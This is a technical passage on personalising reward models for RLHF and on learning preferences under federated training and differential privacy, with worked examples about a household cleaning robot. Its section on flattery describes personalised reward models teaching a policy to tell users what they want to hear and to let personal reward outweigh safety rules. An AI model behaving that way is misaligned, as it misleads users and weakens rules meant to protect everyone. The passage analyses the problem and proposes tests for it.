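When the rewards don't have a low rank, a low-rank model mispredicts held-out entries of the reward matrix. The completed matrix above predicts that Chloe gives mopping 1.5. If she gives it −3, one feature isn't enough, and a second one, such as wet floors, might explain the difference. In a larger matrix, held-out error should fall when the developer allows a higher rank. But if each resident wants the robot to park in their own room and doesn't care about the other rooms, the matrix needs as many features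 as there are residents. Other people's rewards then can't predict the missing ones, however many entries the robot samples.

Errors for users with rare preferences are the hardest to notice. Suppose Dan likes vacuuming and sweeping exactly as much as Ana does but is allergic to mopping fluid. The matrix predicts a reward of 3 for mopping, but his true reward is −10. If 10 users in 1,000 had this error of 13 and everyone else had an error of 0.1, the average error would be only 0.23. A developer who looked only at the average could miss the problem, but a list of the users with the largest errors would show it. The theorem of Nagaraj and colleagues rules out such cases by assuming that the reward matrix is incoherent, which means its information isn't concentrated in a few entries.

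Even a list of errors helps only if the held-out data include the relevant entry. If the robot samples 1% of entries at random, it will ask only one in a hundred users like Dan about mopping beforehand. It makes sense to ask every user directly about the few actions that could do serious harm, instead of inferring those rewards from other people's.

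## Fitting a reward function for each user

Shared structure leaves only a few numbers to learn about each person, but most people give an agent very little data to learn them from. Whether it is worth trying depends on how much the agent's choices improve when it knows the user, as in the two-answer game of Barreto and colleagues. If z(u) is the probability that user u prefers the first answer, the best success rates in that game are

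without knowing the user: max( E[z], 1 − E[z] )

knowing the user: E[ max(z, 1 − z) ]

An agent that knows which user it is serving succeeds at least as often as one that doesn't, because each user's max(z, 1 − z) is at least as large as both z and 1 − z. In Elm Court, 75% of residents choose the evening 65% of the time, and the rest choose noon 95% of the time. An agent that doesn't know which resident it is serving succeeds 50% of the time. An agent that knows succeeds 0.75 × 65% + 0.25 × 95% = 72.5% of the time.

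This guarantee assumes that the agent knows z(u), and acting on a poor estimate can be worse than treating everyone alike. Suppose 90% of users choose answer A nine times in ten, and the other 10% choose answer B nine times in ten. Always giving A succeeds 82% of the time, and knowing each user's type would raise this to 90%. But an agent that guesses each user's type correctly only 80% of the time, and acts on the guess, succeeds 74% of the time. It does worse than always giving A because 69% of the users it guesses prefer B actually prefer A.

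### Weights on shared features

Barreto and colleagues write the reward of user h as

r(x, y; h) = w_h · φ(x, y)

where φ(x, y) is a list of feature scores for answer y to prompt x, and w_h contains the user weights. Training has two stages. The developer first learns the features and the weights of all the annotators together, using comparisons labelled by annotator. Then the developer freezes the features and fits only w_h for each new user. This second stage is ordinary logistic regression, which is cheap enough to run on the user's own device.

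Suppose Eva moves in with Ana, Ben and Chloe, and the robot already scores cleaning plans for cleanliness and quiet. Eva makes three choices:

| Eva's choice | Difference in cleanliness | Difference in quiet |
|---|---|---|
| A quieter plan over a cleaner one | −1 | +2 |
| The cleaner of two equally quiet plans | +1 | 0 |
| The quieter of two equally clean plans | 0 | +1 |

Call the differences in each row d_i. The robot finds the weights that minimise

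−Σ_i log σ( w · d_i ) + ½ ‖w‖²

The last term keeps the weights small. Without it, the problem would have no solution, because weights of 1 and 1 explain all three choices, and doubling them would always improve the fit. With the term, Eva's weights are 0.23 for cleanliness and 0.75 for quiet. If vacuuming tonight adds one point of cleanliness and costs one point of quiet, the predicted chance of her choosing it is σ(0.23 − 0.75), or 37%. If she had made each choice ten times, the weights would be 1.4 and 2.1, and the chance would be 33%.

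To test the method, Barreto and colleagues simulated users who liked or disliked each of 13 measurable properties of a text, such as its length or its number of adverbs. The model had to learn useful features itself. After ten comparisons from each of 500 new users, it predicted about 70% of their other choices. The researchers also refitted the last layer of an ordinary reward model, trained without annotator labels, to the same ten comparisons, but this did not improve its predictions. Pooled training had apparently lost the features on which users differed, so developers need annotator labels from the start if they want to add personal weights later.

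### Prototypes and clusters

Another way to limit what the agent has to learn is to describe each person as a blend of a few typical users. In the main version of PAL, which Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PAL*, proposed, every user has an ideal point, and an answer's reward falls with its squared distance from that point:

r(x, y; u) = −‖ f(x, y) − f(a_u) ‖², with a_u = w_u1 · p₁ + … + w_uK · p_K

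The function f places answers and ideal points in a shared space, p₁ to p_K are prototypes, and the user's proportions w_uk are non-negative and add up to 1. If the ideal summary length is 50 words for one prototype and 250 for the other, a user with proportions of one quarter and three quarters has an ideal length of 200 words. The agent only has to learn the proportions. But the model can't represent someone who wants 400 words, however many comparisons they make. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest adding prototypes as new kinds of user arrive.

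They also proved that the number of comparisons needed from each user grows with the number of prototypes K rather than with D, the size of the text representation. However, learning the shared part requires a number of users proportional to D², which is roughly a million users if D is 1,000, ignoring constant factors.

Clustering is stricter still, since it puts each user entirely in one group. *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* (Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha, 2026) describes an algorithm that fits a reward model to each cluster and assigns each person to the cluster whose model makes their choices most probable. A new user needs to answer only enough questions to identify their cluster, but they then share a reward model with everyone else in it.

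### A latent variable

The methods above fit numbers to each new user. Poddar, Wan and colleagues, in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, instead train a neural network, the encoder, to estimate them in one pass. The encoder reads a handful of the user's comparisons and outputs a normal distribution over a vector z, which stands for everything about the user that affects their choices. A second network, the decoder, predicts the reward r(x, y, z). Training maximises

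E[ log P(choices | z) ] − λ · KL( q(z | comparisons) ‖ N(0, I) )

The first term favours values of z that predict the user's choices. The second penalises differences between the encoder's distribution q and a standard normal distribution, which makes the encoder less likely to overfit to a few answers.

Because the encoder also estimates the uncertainty in z, the agent can pick the questions whose answers should reduce that uncertainty most. A question that everyone answers the same way, such as whether they like a broken plate, would reduce it very little. In simulated robot tasks, this method achieved the same performance with about half as many questions.

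The rewards also had different scales for different values of z, which made it hard to train one policy for all users, so the researchers replaced each reward with the probability that the user would prefer that outcome to the others in the data. This is a Borda count calculated for one person, so it doesn't mix different people's preferences.

The encoder can quickly estimate a user's reward function from answers to as few as two to eight questions, but the estimate may not be the best fit. *VISTA* (2026), which infers people's values from survey answers, therefore starts from this estimate and improves it with 100 optimisation steps while holding the decoder fixed.

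### Adapters and starting weights

A developer who wants more flexibility can change the reward model's own parameters for each user. A low-rank adapter does this by adding a small correction to a large weight matrix W:

W_u = W + B · A_u

If W has 4,096 rows and columns and the correction has rank 8, B and A_u each contain 32,768 numbers, compared with almost 17 million in W. Users can share B, which leaves only A_u to fit for each person, but 32,768 numbers are still far too many to determine from ten comparisons.

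In *One Adapts to Any* (2026), Cai, Li and colleagues warn that fitting personal parameters from scratch to so little data leads to overfitting. Their own method gives each user just two weights on shared base rewards and learns a good starting point for them, w₀. For each training user, it

1. takes one gradient step from w₀, using 10% of that user's comparisons;
2. tests the adapted weights on the other 90%;
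3. changes w₀ and the base rewards so that the same procedure would do better next time.

The method therefore chooses the starting weights, w₀, by how well they work after adaptation. Suppose w₀ is 1 for cleanliness and 0 for quiet. One gradient step on Eva's three choices, with a step size of 0.5, changes the weights to 0.77 and 0.98. The robot has learned that Eva values quiet, and it keeps most of the initial weight on cleanliness, which reflects that most people like clean floors.

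Adaptation that works for training users may not work for new ones. *Prompt-Space Meta-Learning Does Not Transfer Across Users* (2026) applied the same idea to the prompts of a language model with fixed parameters and found that it failed on new users. The paper attributes the failure to a known risk of training, which can reward shortcuts that suit the training users instead of a general ability to adapt.

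### Written summaries

Nam, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Summarize User Information for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, replace the vector with a few sentences. In their method, PLUS, one language model writes a summary s of the user's past conversations, and a reward model reads it alongside each answer. The developer trains the two in alternation. The reward model learns to predict choices from the summaries, and the summariser receives a reward of

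log σ( r(y_w | s) − r(y_l | s) )

with y_w again the chosen answer and y_l the rejected one. A summary that leads to a 90% prediction for the chosen answer earns −0.11, and one that leaves the prediction at 50% earns −0.69.

This training changes what the summaries contain. One simulated user wanted to talk about cats, but the untrained summariser wrote that the user liked short, factual information. After training, it wrote that the user was interested in cats and not in dogs. On a harder test, summaries from a small summariser trained this way led to 69% accuracy, compared with 59% for summaries from GPT-4o, a much larger model without this training. People can also read and correct a summary, which they can't do with a vector.

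The designs differ in what they need from a new user:

| Design | What the agent stores about a user | What the user has to provide |
|---|---|---|
| Shared features | One weight per feature | About 10 to 30 comparisons |
| Prototypes | Proportions of a few typical users | About 10 to 20 comparisons |
| Clusters | A cluster label | Enough comparisons to identify the cluster |
| Latent variable | A vector | 2 to 8 comparisons |
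| Low-rank adapter | Thousands of parameters | Far more comparisons than the other designs |
| Learned starting weights | A few adjusted weights | A few conversations, or about 50 comparisons |
| Written summary | A few sentences | Past conversations, with or without comparisons |

These are the numbers researchers tried in different experiments, most of them with simulated users, so they don't establish what real people would need.

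### Results with simulated users

Most of these tests simulate each user with a simple rule. Each "pets" user prefers to hear about either dogs or cats. Each "criteria" user judges chatbot answers by GPT-4's scores for one quality, such as helpfulness or honesty. Each summary-length user always prefers longer summaries or always prefers shorter ones. The table gives the share of held-out choices that each model predicted correctly. Its reruns of the latent-variable method come from Nam and colleagues and from *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kim and Kim, 2026).

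| Method and test | Shared model | Personalised model |
|---|---|---|
| Prototypes, summary length, new users | 55% | 92% |
| Latent variable, two criteria, original test | 50% | 75% |
| Latent variable, two criteria, Kim and Kim | 62% | 62% |
| Latent variable, two criteria, Nam and colleagues | 58% | 58% |
| Written summaries, pets | 44% | 100% |
| Written summaries, two criteria | 58% | 69% |
| Written summaries, four criteria | 54% | 62% |

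The latent-variable method gained 25 percentage points in the original test but almost nothing in either rerun. The reruns used different language models and may have differed in other ways, but the original result is fragile.

Nam and colleagues report an improvement of 11–77% over a shared model. The lower figure fits the relative gain on the four-criteria test with a larger reward model, where accuracy rose from 56.3% to 62.5%. The upper figure refers to the pets test, but they report accuracies of 44.2% and 99.8% there, a relative gain of 126%. A large gain is easy on the pets test because half the users want dogs and half want cats, so no shared model can do much better than chance, and one comparison is enough to tell which half a user belongs to.

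In a harder version of the test, the models were trained on dogs and cats and then tested on users who preferred rabbits or birds. PLUS still predicted 94% of choices, while the latent-variable model fell to 45%. PLUS had apparently learned to look for whatever animal the user liked.

### Results with real people

Personalisation helps much less when the judgements come from real people. Cai and colleagues compared several methods on two datasets. PRISM has about six conversations from each of 1,287 people. The other dataset contains 40 annotators' judgements of Reddit summaries, and the methods could use 150 comparisons from each training user and 50 from each new user.

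| Method | PRISM | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| One shared Bradley-Terry model | 64.4% | 68.1% |
| Shared features | 63.0% | 68.6% |
| Prototypes | 61.5% | 66.5% |
| Latent variable | 64.3% | 67.8% |
| Written personas | 64.4% | 68.1% |
| Learned starting weights | 64.9% | 69.3% |

The shared-features row shows LoRe, a method that Barreto and colleagues say has the same architecture as theirs. On PRISM, only the learned starting weights beat the shared model, by half a point. A newer base model raised their score by another 0.4 points, nearly as much as personalisation did. Better base rewards could explain part of the half-point gain. The method took a single adaptation step with a learning rate of 0.001, which may have barely moved the personal weights.

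PLUS did somewhat better in its own test on PRISM. After training on data from 1,000 people, it correctly predicted 62.9% of their choices in new conversations, against 59.8% for a shared model, but it did poorly on people outside the training data. A model given users' survey ratings of what they wanted from a chatbot scored 62.6%, so asking people what they wanted worked about as well as inferring it.

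Nam and colleagues also gave the summaries to larger models. For people who weren't in the summariser's training data, a summary raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 66% to 72%, but GPT-4.1 scored 74% with or without one. In a separate test, the answers GPT-4o wrote with a summary beat its usual answers in 72% of comparisons. A reward model given the users' survey ratings judged these comparisons, so the result doesn't show that the users themselves would have preferred the answers written with a summary.

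The gains from clustering were just as small. Shashidhar and colleagues divided 21 Reddit annotators into two groups, each with its own model. These models predicted 53.2% and 52.7% of choices, against 52.1% for a shared model. They don't report the shared model's accuracy within each group, so one group may have been easier to predict. The shared model in Cai and colleagues' comparison did far better on judgements from the same source, probably because it started from a much stronger base model.

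The gains may be small partly because real annotators disagree less than simulated ones. Chen and colleagues point out that strict instructions make annotators apply the researchers' criteria instead of their own. On a dataset of image preferences, PAL predicted 70.5% of choices, against 68.0% for the previous best model, but it could beat that model even with a single prototype, and so without personalisation. Inconsistent choices also limit accuracy. If people pick their favourite only 80% of the time, as the three-day retest of chatbot comparisons suggested, even a perfect model of each person would predict only 80% of their choices.

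### Benchmarks and the policies they are meant to predict

In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) tried to separate personal preferences from general quality. They took 2,830 questions from different users, each with a list of what that user wanted the answer to cover. For each question, a language model wrote one answer that followed the list and one that avoided it. Human annotators rated both as good answers in general, but for meeting the user's needs they gave the first about 4.9 out of 5 and the second about 1.5.

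In the main test, the researchers withheld all information about the user. Gemini 3 Flash did best, picking the right answer 72% to 76% of the time, depending on the topic. The 76% shows how far general judgement goes without personalisation. Some of it may also reflect quality, since the annotators rated the rejected answers slightly lower for relevance and helpfulness. When given the user's list, the model scored 98% to 99%.

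Adding the users' past questions to the prompt made general reward models worse. Training a separate model to turn those questions into a list of likely needs worked better. The researchers also trained five kinds of reward model in two sizes, with and without information about the user. An ordinary Bradley-Terry model without that information scored highest in all three topic areas. The test put the personalised methods at a disadvantage, because the benchmark has only one question per user and the researchers had to adapt those methods to it.

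A high benchmark score is useful only if it leads to better answers. Ma and colleagues tested this by using six reward models to pick the best of 16 answers and, separately, to train a policy. They then compared the models' benchmark ranking with the quality of the resulting answers. The rank correlation was 0.26 for picking answers and 0.37 for training, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. Two older benchmarks had correlations of 0.14 or less. With only six models, however, a correlation would have to reach about 0.89 to be unlikely to occur by chance.

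The reward model with the lowest benchmark score led to the second-best answers with both methods, while the one with the highest average score led to the best. Training had no KL penalty to keep the policies close to their starting point, and two of the six ended up worse than the untrained model. A developer can use the benchmark to check whether a reward model picks out the answers a user prefers, but would still need to test the trained policy's answers.

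### Too little data about each person

An overfitted personalised model predicts the answers it was fitted to better than the shared model does, but predicts the same user's other answers worse. One remedy is to find out how many answers people need on average before personalisation helps, and to use the shared model for everyone below that number. This is safer than choosing whichever model does better on each user's held-out answers. Ten held-out answers measure accuracy only to within about 30 percentage points either way, so they can't show whether 70% is better than 65%.

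The same noise makes it hard to tell who is badly served. Cai and colleagues report that their method's accuracy was 38% for the worst-served tenth of PRISM users, which is below chance. But if the true accuracy were 65% for everyone and each person had ten test comparisons, the lowest tenth would still score about 37% through bad luck. Their method gives more weight in training to people it predicts badly, and this weighting raised the figure by less than a percentage point. The weighting can help people with unusual tastes, but it also gives more influence to people who answer at random.

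### When the model ignores the user

A latent-variable model can fail without any visible error. The KL penalty is zero if the encoder gives every user the same standard normal distribution, and the decoder can already predict many choices from the text alone. Training may therefore settle on a solution in which z carries no information. This failure, called posterior collapse, reduces the model to a single shared reward function.

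Kim and Kim describe two ways to detect whether the encoder is ignoring users' choices. One is to count how many components of its average output vary between users. In a test with four types of simulated user, no components varied at any penalty weight or model size they tried, and accuracy was 57%, the same as for a shared model. The other is to reverse all of a user's choices, run the encoder again and check whether its output changes.

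Their remedy builds the second test into training. If μ is the encoder's average output and μ_swap its output for the reversed choices, they add a penalty that includes

½ ( 1 + cos(μ, μ_swap) )

This is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they point in opposite directions. Together with changes to the encoder and decoder, it raised accuracy with four user types to about 62%.

A latent variable can vary and still be useless. In the test with two types, 88% of the original method's components varied at one penalty weight, but its accuracy was only 0.1 points above the shared model's. *VISTA* tests personalisation more directly by comparing predictions based on each person's own latent values with predictions based on someone else's. If swapping these values makes no difference, the model isn't personalised, however accurate it is overall.

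### Judging people by their group

It is reasonable to base a first guess about a new user on similar people, but this becomes stereotyping if the user's own choices can't change the guess. Suppose 70% of people in Eva's age group prefer formal answers, and everyone picks their preferred style 80% of the time. Before Eva answers anything, the chance that she prefers casual answers is 30%. It rises to 63% if she picks a casual answer once, and to 87% if she does so twice. A model that combines the evidence properly therefore revises its first guess quickly, while one that assigns her to a cluster by age keeps the same guess whatever she picks.

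A developer can test for this problem by changing only the group label in a user's profile and measuring how much the predicted rewards change. The change should shrink as the user gives more answers. Leaving the label out may reduce accuracy only slightly, since annotators' traits explained little of the variation in the PluriHarms ratings. Other details can still reveal a user's group, so the developer should also compare errors between members whose choices are typical of the group and those whose choices aren't.

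### Flattery and safety rules

Some people choose answers that agree with them, even when the answers are wrong. An accurate personalised reward model will learn this preference, and a policy trained on it will tell those people what they want to hear. Accuracy on held-out choices can't reveal the problem, because the flattering answer is the one they choose. A better test is to ask the policy the same factual question with profiles of users with opposite opinions, and check that the facts in its answers stay the same even if the tone changes.

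The line isn't always clear. In one of Nam and colleagues' examples, a user whose summary mentioned autonomy asked why people like cats. The personalised answer said that a cat's autonomy might resonate with the user's appreciation of independence. Appealing to the user's values in this way is harmless in an answer about cats, but it would be worrying in an answer about the user's business plan.

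A similar problem arises when a model treats safety rules as one more preference. PRISM asks people how much safety matters to them in a chatbot, and their ratings vary. When another user in Nam and colleagues' study asked the chatbot for the most offensive thing possible, it declined "given your preferences". The refusal was sensible, but the reason suggests that someone with other preferences might have received a different answer.

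Barreto and colleagues suggest adding fixed features for qualities such as safety and factual accuracy. If these have the same weight for everyone, only the remaining features adapt to the user:

r(x, y; h) = w_h · φ(x, y) + v · ψ(x, y)

Here ψ contains the fixed features and v contains their weights, which are the same for every user. The fixed part reduces both flattery and unsafe personalisation, but it doesn't rule them out, because a large personal reward can outweigh it. For example, an answer that loses 5 points for being dangerous but gains 8 for qualities a particular user loves still beats a safe answer that scores 0.

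The developer can enforce rules that should hold for everyone by first filtering out answers that break them, then using the personal reward only to rank the rest. The filter will make mistakes, so the developer needs to test it with the same dangerous requests under many profiles, including those of people who say they don't care about safety. If some profiles receive dangerous answers more often than others, personalisation is weakening the rules.

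## Learning when users' rewards cannot be collected in one place

The better an agent learns what someone wants, the more its records reveal about them. A resident who never lets the robot vacuum before noon probably works at night. *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (Cho and Sun, 2026) gives the example of a chatbot user who mentions being 35, working as a software engineer in the Bay Area and having early-onset Parkinson's disease, then asks about changing medication. Deleting the user's name would not make that record anonymous. Even a choice between two answers can be sensitive. *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) points out that investment advisers who judge a model's recommendations may reveal their strategies and appetite for risk.

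A developer could protect users' privacy by deleting the record of who made each judgement. But then the developer can't tell from choices between two options who wants what, or even which option has the highest average reward. The developer could instead limit what data leaves each user's device, or add random errors that hide individual answers.

### What the server receives

The company that trains the agent usually runs a central server. What it can learn depends on what the users' devices send:

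| What the server receives | What the company can learn |
|---|---|
| Judgements linked to users | Shared features and each user's weights |
| Judgements with random errors | Average choices, and with far more data, links between one person's answers |
| Model updates from each device | A shared model, and often something about each user |
| Only the finished shared model | What users have in common, and sometimes what one user added |

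The server can also query each agent. In *FedHQL* (Fan, Ma and colleagues, 2023), the server sends out a situation and each agent returns the total reward it expects from each possible action. The server averages these estimates and adds a bonus for actions where they vary, because variation suggests that the agents still have something to learn there. The server never receives the agents' data or models.

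However, all the agents in that method have the same reward function. If Ben's robot had to report how much he values vacuuming tonight, it would reveal the preference he wanted to keep private. The reports would also vary because residents disagree, so the server would keep exploring the actions they disagree about most.

### Training on users' devices

Federated learning trains a shared model while the data stay where they are. In each round,

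1. the server sends the current model to some of the devices;
2. each device trains it for a few steps on its own user's data;
3. each device sends back the change in the model's parameters;
4. the server adds the average change to the shared model.

Averaging the parameters trained on each user's device can fail to minimise users' total loss when they want different things. Suppose the model has one parameter w, Ana's loss is (w − 1)² and Ben's is 3(w + 1)². Their total loss is lowest at w = −0.5, closer to Ben's optimum because his loss rises faster. But if each device trains until it reaches its user's optimum, the devices send back 1 and −1. These average to 0 because both values get equal weight, regardless of how strongly each user's data favour their own optimum.

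Zhu, Heath and Mitra (2024), in *Towards Fast Rates for Federated and Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, correct this drift for agents that share a transition rule but have different rewards. Each device remembers the average gradient from the start of the round, ḡ(w̄), and takes steps of

w ← w − η · [ g_i(w) − g_i(w̄) + ḡ(w̄) ]

Here g_i is the device's own gradient, w̄ is the model it received and η is the step size. The last term moves the model in the direction that suits everyone, and the first two adjust for how the device's own gradient has changed since the round began. The method gives all users the same policy, even though their rewards differ. Under a condition that rules out poor stopping points, it reaches the best policy for the average reward, and the error shrinks in proportion to the number of agents.

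*FedRLHF* (Fan, Tan and colleagues, 2025) keeps a separate reward function on each device. This function adds the user's feedback, multiplied by a weight λ, to a built-in reward for the task. Each device trains the policy on its own reward function and sends only the change in the policy. All users share the averaged policy, which each device can adapt further.

In a test with ten users of a film database, the model predicted whether someone would give a film at least four stars. Accuracy rose from 63% to 78% over five rounds. The ranking of films matched some users' tastes much better than others', with correlations between 0.06 and 0.61. In a second test, five simulated review sites trained a small language model to write positive reviews, and the average reward roughly matched that of central training. The second result comes from a single run, and programs generated the feedback in both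 tests.

The method's convergence guarantee also doesn't ensure that it reaches the best policy, because the bound on the distance from that policy contains a term proportional to λ that doesn't shrink with more rounds or more users. The bound is therefore loosest when the agent gives the most weight to individual users' feedback.

### Several selectors and a majority vote

In *Towards Federated RLHF with Aggregated Client Preference for LLMs*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024) train a selector, a language model that reads two answers and picks the better one. In the simpler version, FedBis, all devices train one shared selector. In FedBiscuit, the server keeps three or five selectors. Each device measures how badly each selector predicts its user's choices and sends these losses to the server, which assigns the user to a group that trains one selector. The selectors then vote on pairs of new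 answers, and the server trains one chatbot for all users on the majority's choices.

The researchers tested this on 53 annotators' judgements of Reddit summaries. The table shows how often another AI model preferred summaries written by a chatbot with 2 billion parameters to summaries written by people. Before this training, the figure was 67%.

| Selector's base model | One selector | Three selectors | Five selectors |
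|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2, 0.5 billion parameters | 86.7% | 78.5% | 74.0% |
| Gemma, 2 billion | 77.3% | 83.8% | 83.1% |
| LLaMA-2, 7 billion | 82.6% | 81.9% | 79.3% |

Grouping helped with only one of the three base models. Wu and colleagues explain that these annotators met regularly to agree on their criteria, so they disagreed little. On a question-answering task with 200 simulated users, several selectors usually did slightly better than one, but most differences were within the margin of error. Neither test measured whether the chatbot suited each user's preferences.

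FedBiscuit also keeps its groups the same size, which works against minorities. If 10% of users prefer quiet and there are three groups, these users can make up at most 30% of any group. Even if they had their own selector, the other two could outvote it.

### Why scarce data make a latent variable collapse

Posterior collapse leaves the latent variable z with no information about the user. Koo, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue in *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences* that federated training makes this more likely.

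The first is that each device has little data. The gain from predicting the user's choices grows with their number, but the penalty for moving z away from a standard normal distribution doesn't. Suppose z has to move by one standard deviation before the model can use it, which adds a penalty of 0.5. If knowing the user raises the accuracy of predicting each choice from 50% to 60%, the average gain in log-probability is 0.02 per choice, so it takes about 25 choices to outweigh the penalty. With only ten choices, the model does better in training by ignoring the user. If knowing the user raises the accuracy to 80% instead, three choices are enough.

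The other reason is that each device trains on only one person's choices. When a central model trains on Ana's and Ben's choices together, it must use z to account for their differences. Ben's device can instead fit his choices by changing the shared parameters, and Ana's device then changes them back.

The proposed remedy, FedVPA-GP, replaces the standard normal distribution with a mixture of other users' distributions:

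p_i(z) = Σ_j w_j · N( z; μ_j, σ_j² )

Each device learns its own weights w_j, so it can give more weight to people whose choices resemble its user's. If Ben's z is close to that of people like him, the penalty is small and a few choices are enough to outweigh it. The server also sorts users into groups of equal size by their values of z, and training pulls each group towards its own point, far from the others.

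Each device sends its model update and the average and variance of z, which together take only 256 bytes. The server passes these summaries to other devices and uses them to train one policy that takes z as an input. The system also has a single reward model, which can score answers differently for each user.

The test gave half of the simulated users only the helpfulness comparisons from HH-RLHF and the other half only the harmlessness comparisons. GPT-4o then judged how often each method's answers beat those of an untrained model:

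| Method | Helpful, 10 users | Harmless, 10 users | Helpful, 100 users | Harmless, 100 users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedBiscuit | 51.7% | 82.5% | 43.4% | 76.1% |
| Latent variable, standard normal | 66.8% | 89.2% | 53.3% | 80.4% |
| FedVPA-GP | 73.2% | 96.3% | 60.2% | 92.5% |

All three methods did worse with 100 users, because each user then had less data. The unmodified latent-variable method still beat FedBiscuit throughout, so either the latent-variable method collapsed only partially or the two differ in some other way that affects performance. FedVPA-GP also had the advantage of being given the true number of groups.

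How z affects the choice is also unclear. In Koo and colleagues' formula, z adds fixed amounts to the scores for "first answer" and "second answer", whatever those answers contain. Taken literally, this could represent a user's preference for one position over the other, but not a preference for helpful answers. The gains therefore need replication before anyone relies on them.

### What updates and shared models reveal

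Keeping judgements on a device doesn't stop their content from getting out. When a reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, one training step on a single comparison changes the weights by a positive multiple of

φ(chosen answer) − φ(rejected answer)

Anyone who knows the features and which two answers the user compared can infer the choice from an update based on that one comparison. Combining several comparisons in an update makes the individual choices harder to infer. Suppose a robot starts with weights of 0 and takes one training step, with a step size of 0.5, on the three choices Eva made between cleaning plans. It sends the server the resulting weight changes, which are 0 for cleanliness and 0.75 for quiet. The update shows that Eva values quiet, even though her choices never leave the robot.

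Methods that tell users apart reveal more about them. FedBiscuit reveals to the server which group each user belongs to. FedVPA-GP works only if its summaries separate people who want different things, and that separation also makes the summaries revealing. In the film test of FedRLHF, the model fitted a set of numbers to each user's ID. Only Ben's data would change Ben's numbers, so averaging the models wouldn't hide his numbers.

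Secure aggregation, a cryptographic technique that shows the server only the sum of all updates, would hide Eva's update among the others. But it would also hide the losses and summaries that these methods use to group people.

Even the finished model can give someone away. Suppose it contains the average score for vacuuming tonight, which is 1.5 for Ana and Chloe. After Ben joins, the average falls to −1/3. Anyone with both versions can calculate his score:

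3 × (−1/3) − 2 × 1.5 = −4

These examples show that leakage is possible, but there is little evidence on how much happens in practice. The main experiments with FedRLHF, FedBiscuit and FedVPA-GP measure the quality of the trained models and don't include an attack by the server. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that a formal guarantee for FedRLHF would require differential privacy. Cho and Sun cite attacks that extracted training text from language models or revealed whether a particular record was in the training data. Those attacks don't show how much a reward model reveals about the people who made the comparisons.

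### Adding errors to the answers

Differential privacy limits what anyone can infer, whatever method they use. An algorithm M has this property if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set of outputs O,

P( M(D) ∈ O ) ≤ e^ε · P( M(D′) ∈ O ) + δ

With ε = 1 and δ = 0, changing one record can multiply the probability of an output by at most 2.7. A smaller ε gives more privacy, and δ is a small allowance for cases where the guarantee fails.

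Randomised response achieves this for a single choice. Before an answer leaves the device, the device keeps it with probability

α = e^ε / (e^ε + 1)

and reverses it otherwise. With ε = 1, it keeps the true answer 73% of the time. If Ben's robot reports that he prefers noon, he can plausibly say that the robot reversed his answer.

The developer can still recover averages. If 70% of residents prefer the evening, about 59% of the reports will favour it, since 0.73 × 70% + 0.27 × 30% ≈ 59%. The developer can reverse this calculation to recover the 70%. But the difference between the two options shrinks to 2α − 1 of its original size, or 0.46 when α = 0.73. The number of answers needed grows with the inverse square of this fraction, so the developer needs about 1 / 0.46² ≈ 4.7 times as many for the same precision.

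The reward model has to allow for the reversals. Wu, Thareja and colleagues (2025), in *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy*, replace the Bradley-Terry probability with

P(report y ≻ y′) = α · σ( r(y) − r(y′) ) + (1 − α) · σ( r(y′) − r(y) )

Without this change, a true reward gap of 3 would look like 0.89, and no gap could look larger than ε.

They prove that the trained policy falls short of the best one by an amount roughly proportional to

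1 / [ (e^ε − 1)² · n ]

for n comparisons and ε up to 1. Their lower bound has the same form for large n, so no other method that randomises each answer on the device can improve much on this rate.

Their experiment used 38,821 comparisons of chatbot answers. The third column below multiplies this number by (2α − 1)², to show how many exact answers would carry about as much information:

| ε | True answers kept | Equivalent exact answers | Win rate |
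|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 97 | 53.0% |
| 0.5 | 62.2% | 2,300 | 55.4% |
| 2 | 88.1% | 22,500 | 60.7% |

Before preference training, the model had a win rate of 53.8%. With about 2,300 test comparisons, each figure could be off by 2 percentage points, so only the result for ε = 2 is clearly better than this baseline. Ordinary DPO on the exact answers reached 70.4%, but it is a different algorithm, so the randomised answers may not explain the whole gap.

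### Trusting the server to add the noise

Privacy requires much less noise if users trust the server with their exact answers and only need protection from people who see the trained model. Suppose 10,000 residents vote on a cleaning time and ε is 1. Randomising every vote gives the estimated count a typical error of 96 votes. A trusted server can give the same protection by adding noise of about 1.4 votes to the total, because one resident can change the true count by only 1.

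Cho and Sun apply this idea to reward models. They keep a language model's features fixed and train only the weights applied to them. At each step, the server limits how far any one comparison can move the weights, then adds random noise. The policy depends on the data only through this reward model, so deriving it causes no further privacy loss. Their guarantee covers the whole record, including the prompt, whereas randomising only the choice would leave the question about Parkinson's exposed.

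For d features, they show that the policy falls short of the best one by at most about

d/n + d/(n²ε²)

ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The first term is the ordinary cost of limited data, and the second is the cost of privacy. With 10,000 comparisons and ε = 0.1, the second term is only 1% of the first, while randomising each answer at that ε would require 400 times as many comparisons. The lower bound matches once n exceeds about d/ε. The constants can hide a further dependence on the number of features, so the true cost may be higher than the formula suggests. *On the Exponential Convergence for Offline RLHF with Pairwise Comparisons* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion when only the choices are private. With enough data, the error of its algorithm falls at the same exponential rate with or without the protection.

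On 8,000 held-out comparisons, Cho and Sun's reward model correctly predicted 58.9% of choices with ε = 0.5 and 59.7% with the weaker privacy of ε = 2. This small gain suggests that the fixed features limited accuracy more than the noise did. Two methods that added noise while training the policy scored 52–53%, though the researchers had to score those policies differently, by checking which answer each policy assigned a higher probability.

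### Protecting everything a person contributed

The guarantees so far protect a single record, but learning what someone wants takes many records. Suppose Ben answers nine questions about noise, always prefers quiet, and his device randomises each answer with ε = 1. The majority of the nine reports will reveal his preference 93% of the time.

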